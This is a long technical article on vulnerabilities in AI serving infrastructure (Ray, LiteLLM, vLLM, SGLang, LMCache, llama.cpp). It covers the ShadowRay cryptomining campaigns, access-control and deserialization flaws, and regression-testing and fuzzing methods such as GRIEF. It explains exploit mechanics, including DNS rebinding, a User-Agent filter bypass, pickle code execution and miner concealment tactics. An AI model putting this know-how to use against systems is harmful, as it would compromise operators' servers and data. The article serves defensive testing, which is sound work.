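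Ray's documentation at the time described an optional mode in which machines proved their identity with certificates. Bishop Fox found that even in this mode, Ray did not appear to support different permissions for different users. An administrator could not, for example, let a colleague view the dashboard without also letting them run code. In Amazon's cloud, Ray's machines had full permissions by default over the owner's virtual machines and file storage, so an intruder could move from the cluster into the rest of the account.

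The flaw in Ray is numbered CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale fixed the other four flaws that researchers published around the same time but left this one unfixed because it did not consider the behaviour a flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* still includes its objection that nobody should use Ray outside a strictly controlled network.

Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that Ray's purpose is to run code on request, so anyone entitled to use a cluster can already run anything on it. For example, a malformed web address could make the dashboard execute code. Anyscale fixed this bug, but pointed out that anyone able to send the address could also have submitted the same code as a job. On this view, the security boundary lies around the cluster, and the operator's network has to keep untrusted people out.

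Anyscale also feared that a login inside Ray might provide only a "facade of security", and that operators might rely on it and neglect the more important network controls. The company still accepted that a login could be useful as an additional layer and promised to add one.

### The ShadowRay campaigns

Attackers were already using the open interface when Anyscale published its defence. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* dates the first known campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical organisations among its targets. Oligo Security, which discovered and named the campaign, found machines that attackers had controlled for at least seven months. The attackers used them to mine cryptocurrency and steal secrets and data.

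*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025) describes a new campaign by different attackers. They found vulnerable clusters by submitting a job that made each one contact a server they were watching. Another job then listed all the machines in the cluster and used Ray's scheduler to start a malicious program on each one. The scheduler is designed to distribute code across the cluster, so the attackers did not need to break into the other machines separately.

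The mining program took about 60% of a cluster's processors, leaving enough for the owner's work to continue. It ran under names that resembled parts of Linux. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while the miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory. The attackers also removed rival miners and blocked them from returning. Infected machines downloaded new instructions every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site for sharing code. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, but by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. When GitHub removed their files a week later, the attackers opened a new repository the same day.

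Job histories, running miners and command sessions on compromised clusters support this account, so the exploitation is well established, but its scale is less clear. Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, up from a few thousand in early 2024, and note that some are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. A caption in the same article describes the growth as tenfold, which would imply an earlier count of at least 20,000. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reports only 315 affected servers in March 2024. Such counts depend on how the scanner recognises Ray and whether it checks that the server accepts jobs.

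The programme of a June 2026 conference held by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, included a talk that described the campaign as still expanding (OWASP, 2026).

### The dispute over secure defaults

Critics accept that a cluster in a well-isolated network is safe from outsiders. Two of them, Lumelsky and Elbaz, argue that in practice operators often ignore the warning in Ray's documentation, and that Anyscale's position gave attackers more time. Because the company treated the behaviour as intended, there was no fixed version to install. A scanner could report CVE-2023-48022, but updating, the usual remedy, would not have helped.

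A flaw published in November 2025 also cast doubt on Anyscale's assumption that operators could keep untrusted requests away from Ray by controlling the network. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) describes an attack on developers who ran Ray on their own computers, where outsiders could not connect to it. The developer only had to open a malicious web page or see a malicious advertisement in Firefox or Safari.

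The attack used DNS rebinding. A browser normally prevents a page from one site from communicating freely with another. It distinguishes sites by name, and the owner of a name decides which network address it leads to. The name of the attacker's site first led to the attacker's server, which delivered the page. The attacker then pointed the name to the developer's computer. The browser still treated it as the same site, so the page could submit a job to Ray.

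Ray tried to block requests from browsers by refusing any whose User-Agent header, which identifies the sending program, began with "Mozilla". But web standards allow a page to change that header, so an attacker could send a different one. A test that tried only the browser's usual header would have missed this flaw. Version 2.52.0 fixed it. On 17 August 2026 CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw and gave US federal agencies three days to update or stop using Ray, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*.

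The same version introduced an optional login based on a token, a secret string that every machine and user of a cluster must present. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, called it the missing layer in Ray's security and announced that it would later become the default. Five days later, the security company VulnCheck issued a new CVE because operators still had to switch the tokens on. The CVE programme had rejected the entry by 2 December (NVD, *CVE-2025-34351*) because it conflicted with the 2023 entry and because the default was not a vulnerability under the vendor's own security model.

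Ray's developers then changed the default in stages, as Ray's documentation explains.

| Version | Local cluster started by a Python program | Main machine started from the command line |
|---|---|---|
| 2.52 | Login only if the operator switches it on | Login only if the operator switches it on |
| 2.59 | Login by default, with an automatically created token | Login if a token exists, otherwise a warning and no login |
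| 2.61 | Login by default, with an automatically created token | Refuses to start without a token |

Operators can still switch off the login in Ray 2.61, but they have to do so on every machine. Ray also rejects a connection when only one side uses a token, so a configuration mistake does not silently remove the protection.

The token's limits give some support to Anyscale's original concern. The token never expires, travels unencrypted over ordinary web connections, and is shared by everyone who uses the cluster. Under Ray's security policy, operators should still isolate clusters at the network level and use a separate cluster for each group of jobs that must not affect one another. Companies that run Ray on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, can now give each user separate access to a cluster.

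The critics' case for requiring a login by default is stronger than the maintainers' case against it. A default login would have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns on any cluster whose token the attackers did not know, even if the operator had not read the documentation. The maintainers were right, though, that a login does not make it safe to put a cluster on the open internet.

### LiteLLM's missing permission check

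LiteLLM is a gateway that gives applications a single interface to more than 100 model providers. An organisation stores its keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers in LiteLLM and gives each employee a separate LiteLLM key with a budget and limited permissions. Employees can then use the models without seeing the providers' keys.

Administrators change the LiteLLM gateway's settings through the endpoint /config/update. In CVE-2026-35029, this endpoint accepted requests from anyone with a valid key. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain in *Security Update* that it did not check the caller's role. They credit the security company Lakera with the discovery. Müller, in *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM*, traced the same error to the function that handles the request. Authentication worked as intended, so the endpoint would have correctly refused a test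 request sent without a key.

An ordinary user could use the settings to take control of the server in several ways. One setting names the dashboard's logo file. If a user changed it to the name of a file containing passwords, the gateway would send that file to anyone who requested the logo. Other settings hold the administrator's user name and password, which the user could replace. Müller created a forwarding rule that sent the password for the gateway's database to an outside server. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), an attacker could also make the gateway load and run Python code, and no configuration change would prevent the attack.

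LiteLLM's developers released a fix on 1 April 2026, and the endpoint has required the administrator role since version 1.83.0. On 13 October, the security company Check Point published a detailed account of the flaw and of a second one, CVE-2026-59823, that could expose providers' keys. Infosecurity Magazine reports that versions 1.83.9 and later include both fixes.

Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes about 3,900 requests to the administrative endpoints of its honeypots between February and June 2026, including about 1,000 to /config/update. Attackers first requested /config/update on 7 April, four days after LiteLLM's own advisory and one day after the CVE entry appeared. Some requests in May were attempts to read files through the logo setting.

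This traffic shows interest in the flaw but not successful use of it. Most senders presented no key or tried well-known defaults such as "sk-1234", and Zenity Labs saw no requests with an ordinary user's key. The attackers were mainly searching for gateways whose owners had never set a secret key. LiteLLM accepts any request when its main key is missing, so these gateways had an authentication problem as well.

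Two tests of the flaw seem to conflict. Zenity Labs carried out the attack on version 1.74.0 with an account that was supposed to have read-only access, and found that version 1.81.0 blocked it. Müller, however, succeeded on the later version 1.81.12 with a regular user's account. Perhaps an intermediate version blocked read-only accounts but not regular ones, or a later change undid the protection. Either way, the result on version 1.81.0 did not show that other roles or later versions were safe.

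Other parts of LiteLLM contained related errors, which researchers had reported to its developers on 19 February 2026. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that LiteLLM checks permissions at two points. A general check controls whether a caller may reach an endpoint, and the endpoint's own code controls what the caller may do there. In CVE-2026-47101, ordinary users could create a key for themselves and specify which endpoints it could reach. LiteLLM stored the list without comparing it with the user's role, so a user could request access to every endpoint. In CVE-2026-47102, users who reached the endpoint for editing their own profile could make themselves administrators by changing their role field. Obsidian Security attributes the errors to an assumption, repeated at each layer, that "someone earlier already checked".

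### The role-by-endpoint test

A tester can find missing access checks by calling every endpoint as every type of user and comparing the results with a table of expected answers. For most gateways, the test needs at least four callers: someone without a key, an ordinary user, a user who belongs to another tenant, and an administrator. A tenant is a customer or department whose data the gateway keeps separate. The tester then repeats the test for each release.

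The table below shows part of such a test for a gateway that resembles LiteLLM. Web servers return status code 401 when a request lacks valid credentials, and 403 when the credentials are valid but do not permit the request.

| Request | No key | Ordinary user of tenant A | User of tenant B | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a model a question (/chat/completions) | 401 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
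| View a key that belongs to A's user (/key/info) | 401 | Allow | 403 | Allow |
| Create a key that can reach every endpoint (/key/generate) | 401 | 403 | 403 | Allow |
| Make A's user an administrator (/user/update) | 401 | 403 | 403 | Allow |
| Delete a shared model (/model/delete) | 401 | 403 | 403 | Allow |
| Change the gateway's settings (/config/update) | 401 | 403 | 403 | Allow |
| Fetch the dashboard's logo (/get_image) | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |

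In a version with CVE-2026-35029, the row for /config/update would fail because the gateway would accept an ordinary user's request. The rows for creating a key and changing a role cover the errors that Obsidian Security found. For those rows, the tester has to include the forbidden value in the request. Ordinary users may create keys and edit their profiles, so a harmless request to the same endpoints would succeed whether or not the errors were present.

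The test takes little enough time and computing power to run before every release. A gateway with 300 endpoints and four types of caller needs 1,200 requests, which take one minute at 50 milliseconds each. The tester can replace the model with a small program that always returns the same sentence, so the test needs no GPU. Most of the work is deciding how the gateway should respond to each request.

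Several details determine whether the results are reliable:

- **The list of endpoints must come from the running program.** A list copied from the documentation will omit endpoints that nobody documented. If the program contains an endpoint that has no row in the table, the release should stop until somebody adds one.
- **Each request must be valid.** If a required field is missing, the server may return an error to everyone, which can look like a refusal. The tester should therefore confirm that the same request succeeds for an administrator.
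- **The test must examine more than the status code.** Several LiteLLM endpoints once returned users' stored password hashes, scrambled forms of their passwords, to anyone with an account. The login page accepted a hash in place of the password. These requests succeeded as intended, and only their contents were wrong. After a refusal, the tester should also check that the setting, key or model is unchanged.
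- **The order of the calls matters.** In CVE-2026-35030, an optional login method in LiteLLM remembered callers by the first 20 characters of their login tokens. Many tokens begin with the same 20 characters, so one caller could receive another's identity. A test can detect this by calling as an administrator and then immediately as an ordinary user.
- **Default passwords need their own column.** The attackers that Zenity Labs observed tried "sk-1234" and similar keys, and the gateway should treat them like a missing key.

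Testers should run the tests in the table against the complete deployed system as well as the program alone. Ollama has no user roles, so the gateway in front of it has to refuse anonymous requests to /api/create and /api/push. If the gateway blocks these requests but the server also accepts direct connections, a test through the gateway will pass even though an attacker can bypass it.

For Ollama and Ray, the tester should therefore repeat the anonymous calls from the internet, the office network, another container on the same machine and a web page in a developer's browser. In 2024, after the first ShadowRay reports, Anyscale released a tool that checks whether outsiders can connect to a cluster's ports. Anyscale warned that the tool could miss an open port if the network was configured unusually. The tool also does not check which program answers on an open port or whether that program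 requires a login. The tester can check both by submitting a harmless job without a token and seeing whether it runs.

The table also illustrates the dispute about Ray. Anyscale's original security model treated a successful anonymous job from inside the cluster's network as correct and only a connection from outside as a failure. Critics counted both as failures. Testing cannot show which security model is right, so the operator has to choose one and write it down before the first test run.

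The permitted requests deserve the same attention as the refusals. When an operator upgrades from Ray 2.59 to 2.61, clients without a token lose access to clusters that previously had no login. The table will then show anonymous requests changing from "Allow" to a refusal, as intended, but it will also show if a scheduled training job or a monitoring program has stopped working because nobody gave it the token. An operator who sees only the broken job may turn the login off to get it running again, and rerunning the table's tests would show that anonymous jobs work again.

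## Security fixes that did not hold or did not spread

A security fix usually removes a mistake from one place in one program. The same mistake may remain in a neighbouring function or in another project that copied the code, inputs that the fix does not cover may still trigger it, and a later change can bring it back. All four problems occurred in inference software or its supporting tools between 2024 and 2026.

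### ShadowMQ

Many programs that spread a model over several processes or machines use ZeroMQ, a messaging library, to pass data between them. Its Python version includes a function, recv_pyobj(), that receives a message and rebuilds a Python object from it with pickle. Since pickle data can specify functions to call, anyone who can deliver a message to recv_pyobj() can run commands on the receiving machine.

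In 2024 Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack used the function on an unauthenticated network socket. Its researchers then found nearly identical code in inference servers from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Modular, and in vLLM and SGLang. They published the findings in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ.

Some of the copying is visible in the source code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both projects. The Hacker News (2025) traces the root cause to Meta's flaw, but the copying that Oligo documents starts with vLLM. Oligo reports the same pattern in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM but does not identify a copied file. Some developers may have made the mistake independently, because recv_pyobj() is a convenient ready-made function.

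| Project | Date in Oligo's timeline | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | October 2024 | JSON instead of pickle |
| vLLM | May 2025 | A new default engine without the flaw |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | A check that the sender knows a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | June 2025 | MessagePack instead of pickle |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete by November 2025 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | None by November 2025 |

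These repairs offer different degrees of protection. JSON is a format for plain data such as numbers, text and lists, so a JSON message cannot make the receiver call a function while decoding it. MessagePack stores similar data more compactly, but it also lets developers define extensions, which can reintroduce pickle.

NVIDIA added a message authentication code (HMAC). The sender calculates a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. This lets the receiver reject messages from anyone without the key, but an attacker who takes over a machine that holds the key can still attach a valid code to a harmful message.

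vLLM's new default engine avoided the flaw without removing it from the old engine, so operators who selected the old one remained vulnerable. The attack was also harder than in Meta's case. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* explains that the unsafe code ran on secondary machines, which received messages from a primary machine. An attacker who had already taken over the primary machine could use the flaw to take over the rest.

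Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet but could link only some of them to inference servers. Configuration limited the exposure further. In Max Serve, for example, the flaw affected only operators who had enabled one experimental option, according to GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability*.

SGLang's problem continued into 2026, when Orca Security reported three more cases of unsafe deserialization. One was in the code for generating images and other media, and another was in the code for disaggregation, which processes prompts on some machines and generates answers on others. Both let strangers run commands if the operator had exposed these features to the network. The third involved crash dumps, the files a program saves when it fails, so a test of network messages alone would have missed it.

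Dependency scanning does not reliably find copied code. A scanner can recognise the FFmpeg library inside OpenCV because FFmpeg is a known product with a version number. But a file that SGLang's developers adapted from vLLM is part of SGLang, and the CVE entry for vLLM does not list SGLang as affected. Developers can reduce this problem by recording the origin and version of every file they copy and following the original project's security notices.

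### The same mistake in LMCache

LMCache stores a language model's intermediate results so that servers such as vLLM can reuse them. In its multiprocess mode, a separate cache server exchanges data with the model's worker processes through ZeroMQ. On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog published CVE-2026-105192, a vulnerability with a severity score of 9.8 that let an attacker run commands on the cache server with a single message.

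The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) dates the first vulnerable version, 0.3.9, to October 2025. The flaw therefore entered LMCache about a month before Oligo published ShadowMQ and remained for almost a year afterwards. LMCache already used MessagePack, but one of its extensions contained pickle data. The server unpacked that data while reading the message, before checking the message's type.

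LMCache's cache server accepted connections only from its own machine by default. But the project's example configuration for Kubernetes made it accept connections on every network interface, and the official containers ran the program as root, the account with full permissions. Operators who followed the example were much more exposed than they would have been with the default setting.

OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), which combines an advisory of 16 October with a machine-written analysis, lists LMCache 0.5.6 as the patched version. It replaces pickle with a MessagePack format that accepts only a fixed list of types. The developers also changed the example configuration to accept only local connections and stopped running the containers as root. These two changes should limit the damage if someone finds another flaw in the message reader.

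Researchers found similar mistakes in at least three other projects in 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220* describes one in LightLLM, which received the data through a WebSocket connection, so a search for ZeroMQ would have missed it. In July, OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) reported a ZeroMQ socket in ktransformers that accepted pickle data on every interface.

The third project, LMDeploy, used recv_pyobj() and checked the type of the object afterwards. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* points out that the check came too late, because any code in the message had already run. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-76850*, a web request could make LMDeploy connect to a machine the attacker chose and receive the harmful message from it. A firewall that blocked incoming ZeroMQ connections would not have stopped this. The developers replaced pickle with JSON in version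 0.16.0.

A defence can also introduce a new flaw. A cache salt is a secret value that hides customers' prompts from one another. Before version 0.30.0, a malformed salt could crash a vLLM server connected to LMCache's multiprocess mode. Tests of such a defence need to cover malformed values as well as the separation between customers.

### Fixes that covered only part of a flaw

vLLM can use a system called Mooncake to transfer cached results between machines. On 19 March 2025 its developers published CVE-2025-29783, a flaw in the connection to Mooncake. Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* describes the same combination of pickle, ZeroMQ and a socket open on all interfaces. The faulty code passed data from the network directly to pickle.loads(), the standard function for reading pickle data, and version 0.8.0 contained the fix.

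Forty-one days later they published a second flaw in the same connection, which OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025) also attributes to pickle over ZeroMQ. This time the code called recv_pyobj(), which calls pickle.loads(). A developer who searched vLLM's files for "pickle.loads" after the first report would not have found this call. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw.

The two flaws are very similar but have different scores. The first has a score of 9.0, on the assumption that the attacker has an account and access to a neighbouring network, while the second has a score of 10.0 without either assumption. A team that used the first score to decide how widely to search could have underestimated the problem.

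Another fix depended on a library that had its own vulnerability. PyTorch, a framework for building and running models, can store weights in files that contain pickle data. vLLM used to load these files without restrictions, which allowed a malicious model to run code (CVE-2025-24357). In January 2025, vLLM 0.7.0 switched on a PyTorch option called weights_only, which is supposed to restrict pickle to harmless types of data. In April, PyTorch's developers disclosed that in version 2.5.1 and earlier, a crafted file could run code despite the option (CVE-2025-32434). vLLM's fix therefore reliably blocked this attack only with PyTorch 2.6.0 or later, which vLLM adopted in version 0.8.0.

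JFrog's *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* describes another way around PyTorch's weights_only option. PyTorch files can contain small programs written in TorchScript, a restricted form of Python. JFrog's example loaded normally with weights_only on, then overwrote files of the attacker's choice when the user ran the model. The attacker could use this to destroy data or to replace a pickle file that another program would later load. A test that only checked whether loading the file ran any commands would have passed.

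NVIDIA also had to fix one flaw twice in its Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to a machine's GPUs. In CVE-2024-0132, the toolkit checked a file path and used it a moment later, and a malicious container image could exploit the gap to reach files outside the container. NVIDIA released a fix in version 1.16.2 in September 2024. Researchers found a way around it, and NVIDIA published CVE-2025-23359 and a second fix, version 1.17.4, in February 2025. A test can catch this kind of flaw only if it changes the path between the check and the use.

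Sometimes a fix is missing from the release that is supposed to contain it. Redis is a database that many services use as a cache. The Hacker News' *Kimi K3 Agents Found Redis Zero-Days and Built RCE Exploit, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the release notes for Redis 8.6.4 listed a new security check, but the source code for that release did not contain it. The check first appeared in version 8.6.5. The change could have passed tests in the developers' working copy while the released program remained vulnerable.

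### A llama.cpp flaw that arrived with an update

llama.cpp is an inference engine written in C and C++. Its optional RPC server lets one machine use the memory and processors of another. The client reserves a buffer on the server and then sends commands that read or write tensors at particular addresses. The server has no login, so it must check every address it receives.

The first serious failure of these checks became public in August 2024. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-42479* (2024) describes how a client could make the server write to any address in its memory. The developers fixed this in build b3561, but according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, builds before b8492 still skipped all bounds checks on a tensor if its buffer field was 0. An attacker could use ordinary commands to learn the addresses of real buffers, which defeated address randomisation, and then take control of the server.

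According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026), the developers' fix rejected tensors without a buffer but did not check the fields that specify the operation and its settings. The project's issue tracker automatically closed the report about these fields for inactivity. The entry lists no fixed version, so it is unclear whether any developer examined the problem.

CVE-2026-137567 followed on 26 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists the affected builds as b11450 up to, but not including, b12658. The command for copying tensors accepted a destination tensor with no elements and an address below the start of its buffer. According to Faisal's *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (2026), the server skipped its bounds check for such a tensor but still copied the data. It presumably took the copy length from the source tensor, since copying zero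 bytes would have been harmless.

Operators who had installed b8492 to escape the earlier flaw were safe from this one until they updated to b11450 or later. The flaw was a regression, because the same attack would have failed on the build before b11450. The CVE description does not identify the change that introduced it, and the range of affected builds alone does not show whether developers weakened an existing check or added new code with an incomplete one.

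Rolling back to b11449 would have removed the RPC flaw but brought back a separate bug that let attackers exhaust the memory of llama.cpp's main server. That bug affected builds from b7118 until b12604 fixed it on 21 November, but b12604 still had the RPC flaw. The developers released b12658, the first build with both fixes, on 24 November.

Faisal also reports that this was the third critical flaw in the RPC server in about five weeks. llama.cpp's documentation calls the component "fragile and insecure" and tells operators not to use it on an open network. Following this advice does not stop an intruder who is already inside the network. The warning resembles Anyscale's original position on Ray.

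### What a security regression test must contain

A test that repeats only the published attack can pass even when the fix is incomplete. A complete fix blocks every input that exploits the flaw, but this test checks only one. Developers usually have that input in front of them while they write the fix, so it is the one they are least likely to miss.

A more useful test has four parts.

| Part | Unsafe deserialization | Bounds checks in llama.cpp |
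|---|---|---|
| Original attack | The harmful pickle message from the report | A tensor whose buffer field is 0 |
| Variants | Other message types, model files, crash dumps and connections that the server opens itself | Tensors with no elements, addresses just outside the buffer, and all other commands that write |
| General property | Received data never makes the program run the sender's code | Every byte the server writes lies inside the client's buffer |
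| Search elsewhere | All functions that use pickle, and other projects with the same code | All code that uses an address from a client |

The general property is the most important part because it tells the tester which results count as failures, including results that nobody has seen before. For llama.cpp, suppose a buffer starts at address *b* and holds *s* bytes, and the server writes *n* bytes (at least one) starting at address *d*. The write is safe if

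b ≤ d and d + n ≤ b + s.

For example, with a 100-byte buffer at address 1,000, a 40-byte write is safe at any address from 1,000 to 1,060. The tester should try 999, 1,000, 1,060 and 1,061, because mistakes are common at the limits. *n* must be the number of bytes that the server actually writes. In CVE-2026-137567, the tensor's stated size was zero, so a test that used this size as *n* would have repeated the server's error.

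The tester should also try very large values of *n*. Computers store addresses in a fixed number of bits, so *d* + *n* can exceed the largest possible value and start again from zero. The second condition would then appear to hold for a write that runs far past the buffer.

If llama.cpp's developers had added these tests when they released b8492 and applied them to every command that writes, the zero-element test would have failed as soon as the faulty change was introduced. A test that only repeated the earlier attack could have missed the flaw. It would have sent a tensor with an empty buffer field, and b11450 could reject that tensor correctly while still accepting the dangerous copy.

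For unsafe deserialization, the tester can write a harmless pickle message that creates an empty file with a unique name. The test fails if the file appears, whatever the server's response. LMDeploy could reject a message as the wrong type after running the code inside it, so a test that checked only for the rejection would pass. For model files, the tester should also run the model after loading it and look for changes to other files, which would catch the overwriting that JFrog demonstrated.

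Testing many variants still cannot show that no harmful input exists. Developers can reduce the problem by removing the dangerous feature, as LMCache and LMDeploy did when they stopped using pickle for these messages. The test can then also check that the code reading network messages never calls pickle. Artifex, which maintains the document program Ghostscript, is trying a similar approach. iTnews' *AI-found Ghostscript flaw turned file uploads into remote code execution* reports that a flaw disclosed in November 2026 was in the same file as one Artifex had fixed in 2018. Artifex now wants to remove the internal operation that keeps making such attacks possible.

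A search for similar mistakes should consider what the code does as well as its wording. Searching for "pickle.loads" is not enough, as the second Mooncake flaw shows, because other functions can call it indirectly. Testers can list those functions, or modify pickle in a test version of the program so that it records every use. Oligo recommends recording calls at runtime and has a commercial interest in doing so, since it sells a product that detects them, but a test team can build a simple version itself. Like AddressSanitizer, this method covers only code that the tests run, so it complements a search of the source files.

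Developers should run the finished test on the last vulnerable version first. If it passes there, it cannot detect the flaw, perhaps because its message is malformed or the relevant feature is off. They should then run it on the package or container that users will install, since the Redis fix was missing from the released source. Version numbers are less reliable evidence of a fix, because Linux distributions often backport them.

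Each test also needs a note explaining which flaw it covers. Otherwise a developer may delete the test or the safeguard because it seems unnecessary. Engineers at Anthropic made a similar change in 2025, when they removed a workaround that had been hiding another bug.

Like the role-by-endpoint test, a security regression test should also include legitimate requests. LMCache 0.5.6 changed its message format, so the cache server and worker processes may be unable to communicate if an operator updates the server first. Testing the two versions together would reveal this.

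## Fuzzing inference servers with concurrent requests

An inference server can fail even when every request is valid and every caller has permission, because concurrent requests share memory and processors. Tests that send one request at a time miss these failures. In May 2026, *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* introduced GRIEF, a fuzzer that searches for them. GRIEF changes a timed sequence of requests, called a trace, whereas most fuzzers change the contents of a single input, such as a file.

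### How requests affect one another

Requests share the key-value cache, where the server keeps intermediate results for each token. When a request finishes or its sender cancels it, the server returns its cache blocks to a common pool and later assigns them to other requests. A request should read only its own results and those of a prefix it is allowed to share. If it reads data left over from an earlier request, its answer may change.

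Requests also share the GPU through batching. The server adds new requests to the batch as earlier ones finish. It can split prefill, the processing of a prompt, into chunks so that other requests make progress in between.

Some servers also offer adapters for particular tasks or customers. A batch can combine requests for the base model with requests for several adapters. The number of adapters per batch is limited, so the scheduler has to track which ones the server has loaded.

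GRIEF assumes the attacker is an ordinary customer who can choose prompts and their timing, cancel requests and, where the service allows it, select an adapter. The attacker cannot choose a victim or see the server's internal state.

### How GRIEF builds and runs a trace

A trace lists what clients do and when. This invented example has four events:

| Time | Event | Request | Prompt family | Adapter |
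|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Send | 1 | A | None |
| 5 ms | Send | 2 | B | X |
| 8 ms | Cancel | 1 | | |
| 9 ms | Send | 3 | A | None |

Requests in the same prompt family have identical text. If one gets a different answer when it runs alongside other requests than when it runs alone, the prompt's wording cannot be the reason. GRIEF also controls which prompts begin with the same text, and therefore which requests may reuse each other's cached results.

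The fuzzer repeats a loop:

1. It selects a saved trace and changes it.
2. It runs the new trace on a live server and records response times, outcomes, memory use and cache events.
3. It checks these records for anomalies.
4. It saves traces that caused anomalies or put the server under unusual pressure, and uses them as starting points for later rounds.
5. It replays suspicious traces under controlled conditions before reporting a bug.

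GRIEF changes traces in three ways. A timing mutation moves events in time, for example by sending request 3 at 7 ms so that it comes before the cancellation. An event mutation adds, removes or alters an event, for example by replacing the cancellation with a dropped connection to test whether the server cleans up properly. Splicing joins parts of different traces, then adjusts the times and removes cancellations of requests that are no longer there. GRIEF can also choose the parts so that one fills the cache just before the other sends a burst of requests.

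### Deciding whether a different answer is a failure

A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss many of these bugs. In the survey of inference engines by Liu and colleagues, more than 35% of bugs had symptoms other than crashes. But an oracle that treated every changed answer as a failure would raise constant false alarms, because rounding can change answers even at temperature 0.

GRIEF therefore works in stages. After every trace, it checks for warning signs that take little compute to detect, such as timeouts, long delays, corrupted answers and cache memory that the server never frees. If it finds one, it replays the trace with greedy decoding and has the server also return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible tokens.

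Let *y* be the original answer and *y′* the answer in the replay. Algorithm 1 in the paper compares them as follows:

1. Find the first position *p* at which the answers differ. If there is none, dismiss the case.
2. List the *N* most probable tokens at that position in the replay.
3. Calculate Δ = L<sub>p</sub>(y′<sub>p</sub>) − L<sub>p</sub>(y<sub>p</sub>), where L<sub>p</sub> gives a token's log-probability in the replay.
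4. If the original token is on the list and Δ is below a tolerance ε, classify the case as a false positive. Otherwise, classify it as a real divergence.

Δ is a difference between logarithms, so it equals the logarithm of how many times more probable the replay's token is than the original. The table applies the rule to two invented cases with *N* = 5 and ε = 0.5.

| | Near-tie | Real divergence |
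|---|---|---|
| Original token and its probability in the replay | "about", 0.44 | "63", 0.0002 |
| Replay token and its probability | "roughly", 0.46 | "87", 0.97 |
| Original token among the top five? | Yes | No |
| Δ | ln(0.46/0.44) ≈ 0.04 | ln(0.97/0.0002) ≈ 8.49 |
| Result | False positive | Real divergence |

A tiny rounding difference could reverse the order of "about" and "roughly". But rounding would have to shift the gap between two scores by about 8.5 to make the model choose "63", so that choice suggests a fault in the server.

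For some configurations, GRIEF can also inspect the cache directly. It looks for signs of a fault, such as a block that two adapters used, or two blocks with the same identifier but different contents. This can reveal one before any answer changes. GRIEF reports such a finding only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the repeat runs.

### Results on vLLM and SGLang

GRIEF ran for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, both serving a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The small model allowed many quick runs. It also left spare capacity on the H100, a powerful data-centre GPU, so overload was unlikely to have caused the failures.

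They report 15 suspected vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed 10 and two received CVE numbers. Their breakdown by type covers only 13.

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or lost isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

### A wrong answer caused by another user's request

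To study one of the vLLM bugs, the researchers switched to an 8-billion-parameter model and gave it math word problems. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside a normal request and ten times alongside a request designed to trigger the bug.

In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 more from a relative. The model correctly answered 87 when it processed the problem alone. When it processed the problem alongside the trigger request, it left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. The wrong answer was fluent, and the server reported no error.

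The researchers concluded that the model had read stale data from the cache. Zyz3366 (2026), in *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource*, had reported the same problem in April. According to that report, vLLM did not clear cache blocks before reusing them, and one user's conversation could appear word for word in another user's answer.

This explanation is now disputed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), last changed on 1 May, recommended a patch. By 25 August, GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) stated that the patch had not worked, and quoted a third party who attributed the different answers to ordinary rounding differences caused by batching. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) still marked the flaw as disputed on 28 October and gave it a low severity score of 2.9.

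Some of the evidence favours a cache fault. Answers stayed the same when the server handled a normal request at the same time, so sharing the server was not enough to change them. The researchers also report that developers reproduced and acknowledged all seven findings of this type.

Other results fit rounding at least as well. The researchers tried three unrelated trigger prompts and got the same wrong answers each time. Leftover data from those prompts should have differed, whereas rounding depends on the shape of the batch and not on the other users' words. The researchers concluded that the bug did not behave like a text leak, although elsewhere in the paper they describe a wrong value as copied from another request. The number 63 could have come from the victim's own problem, where it is the sum of 48 and 15.

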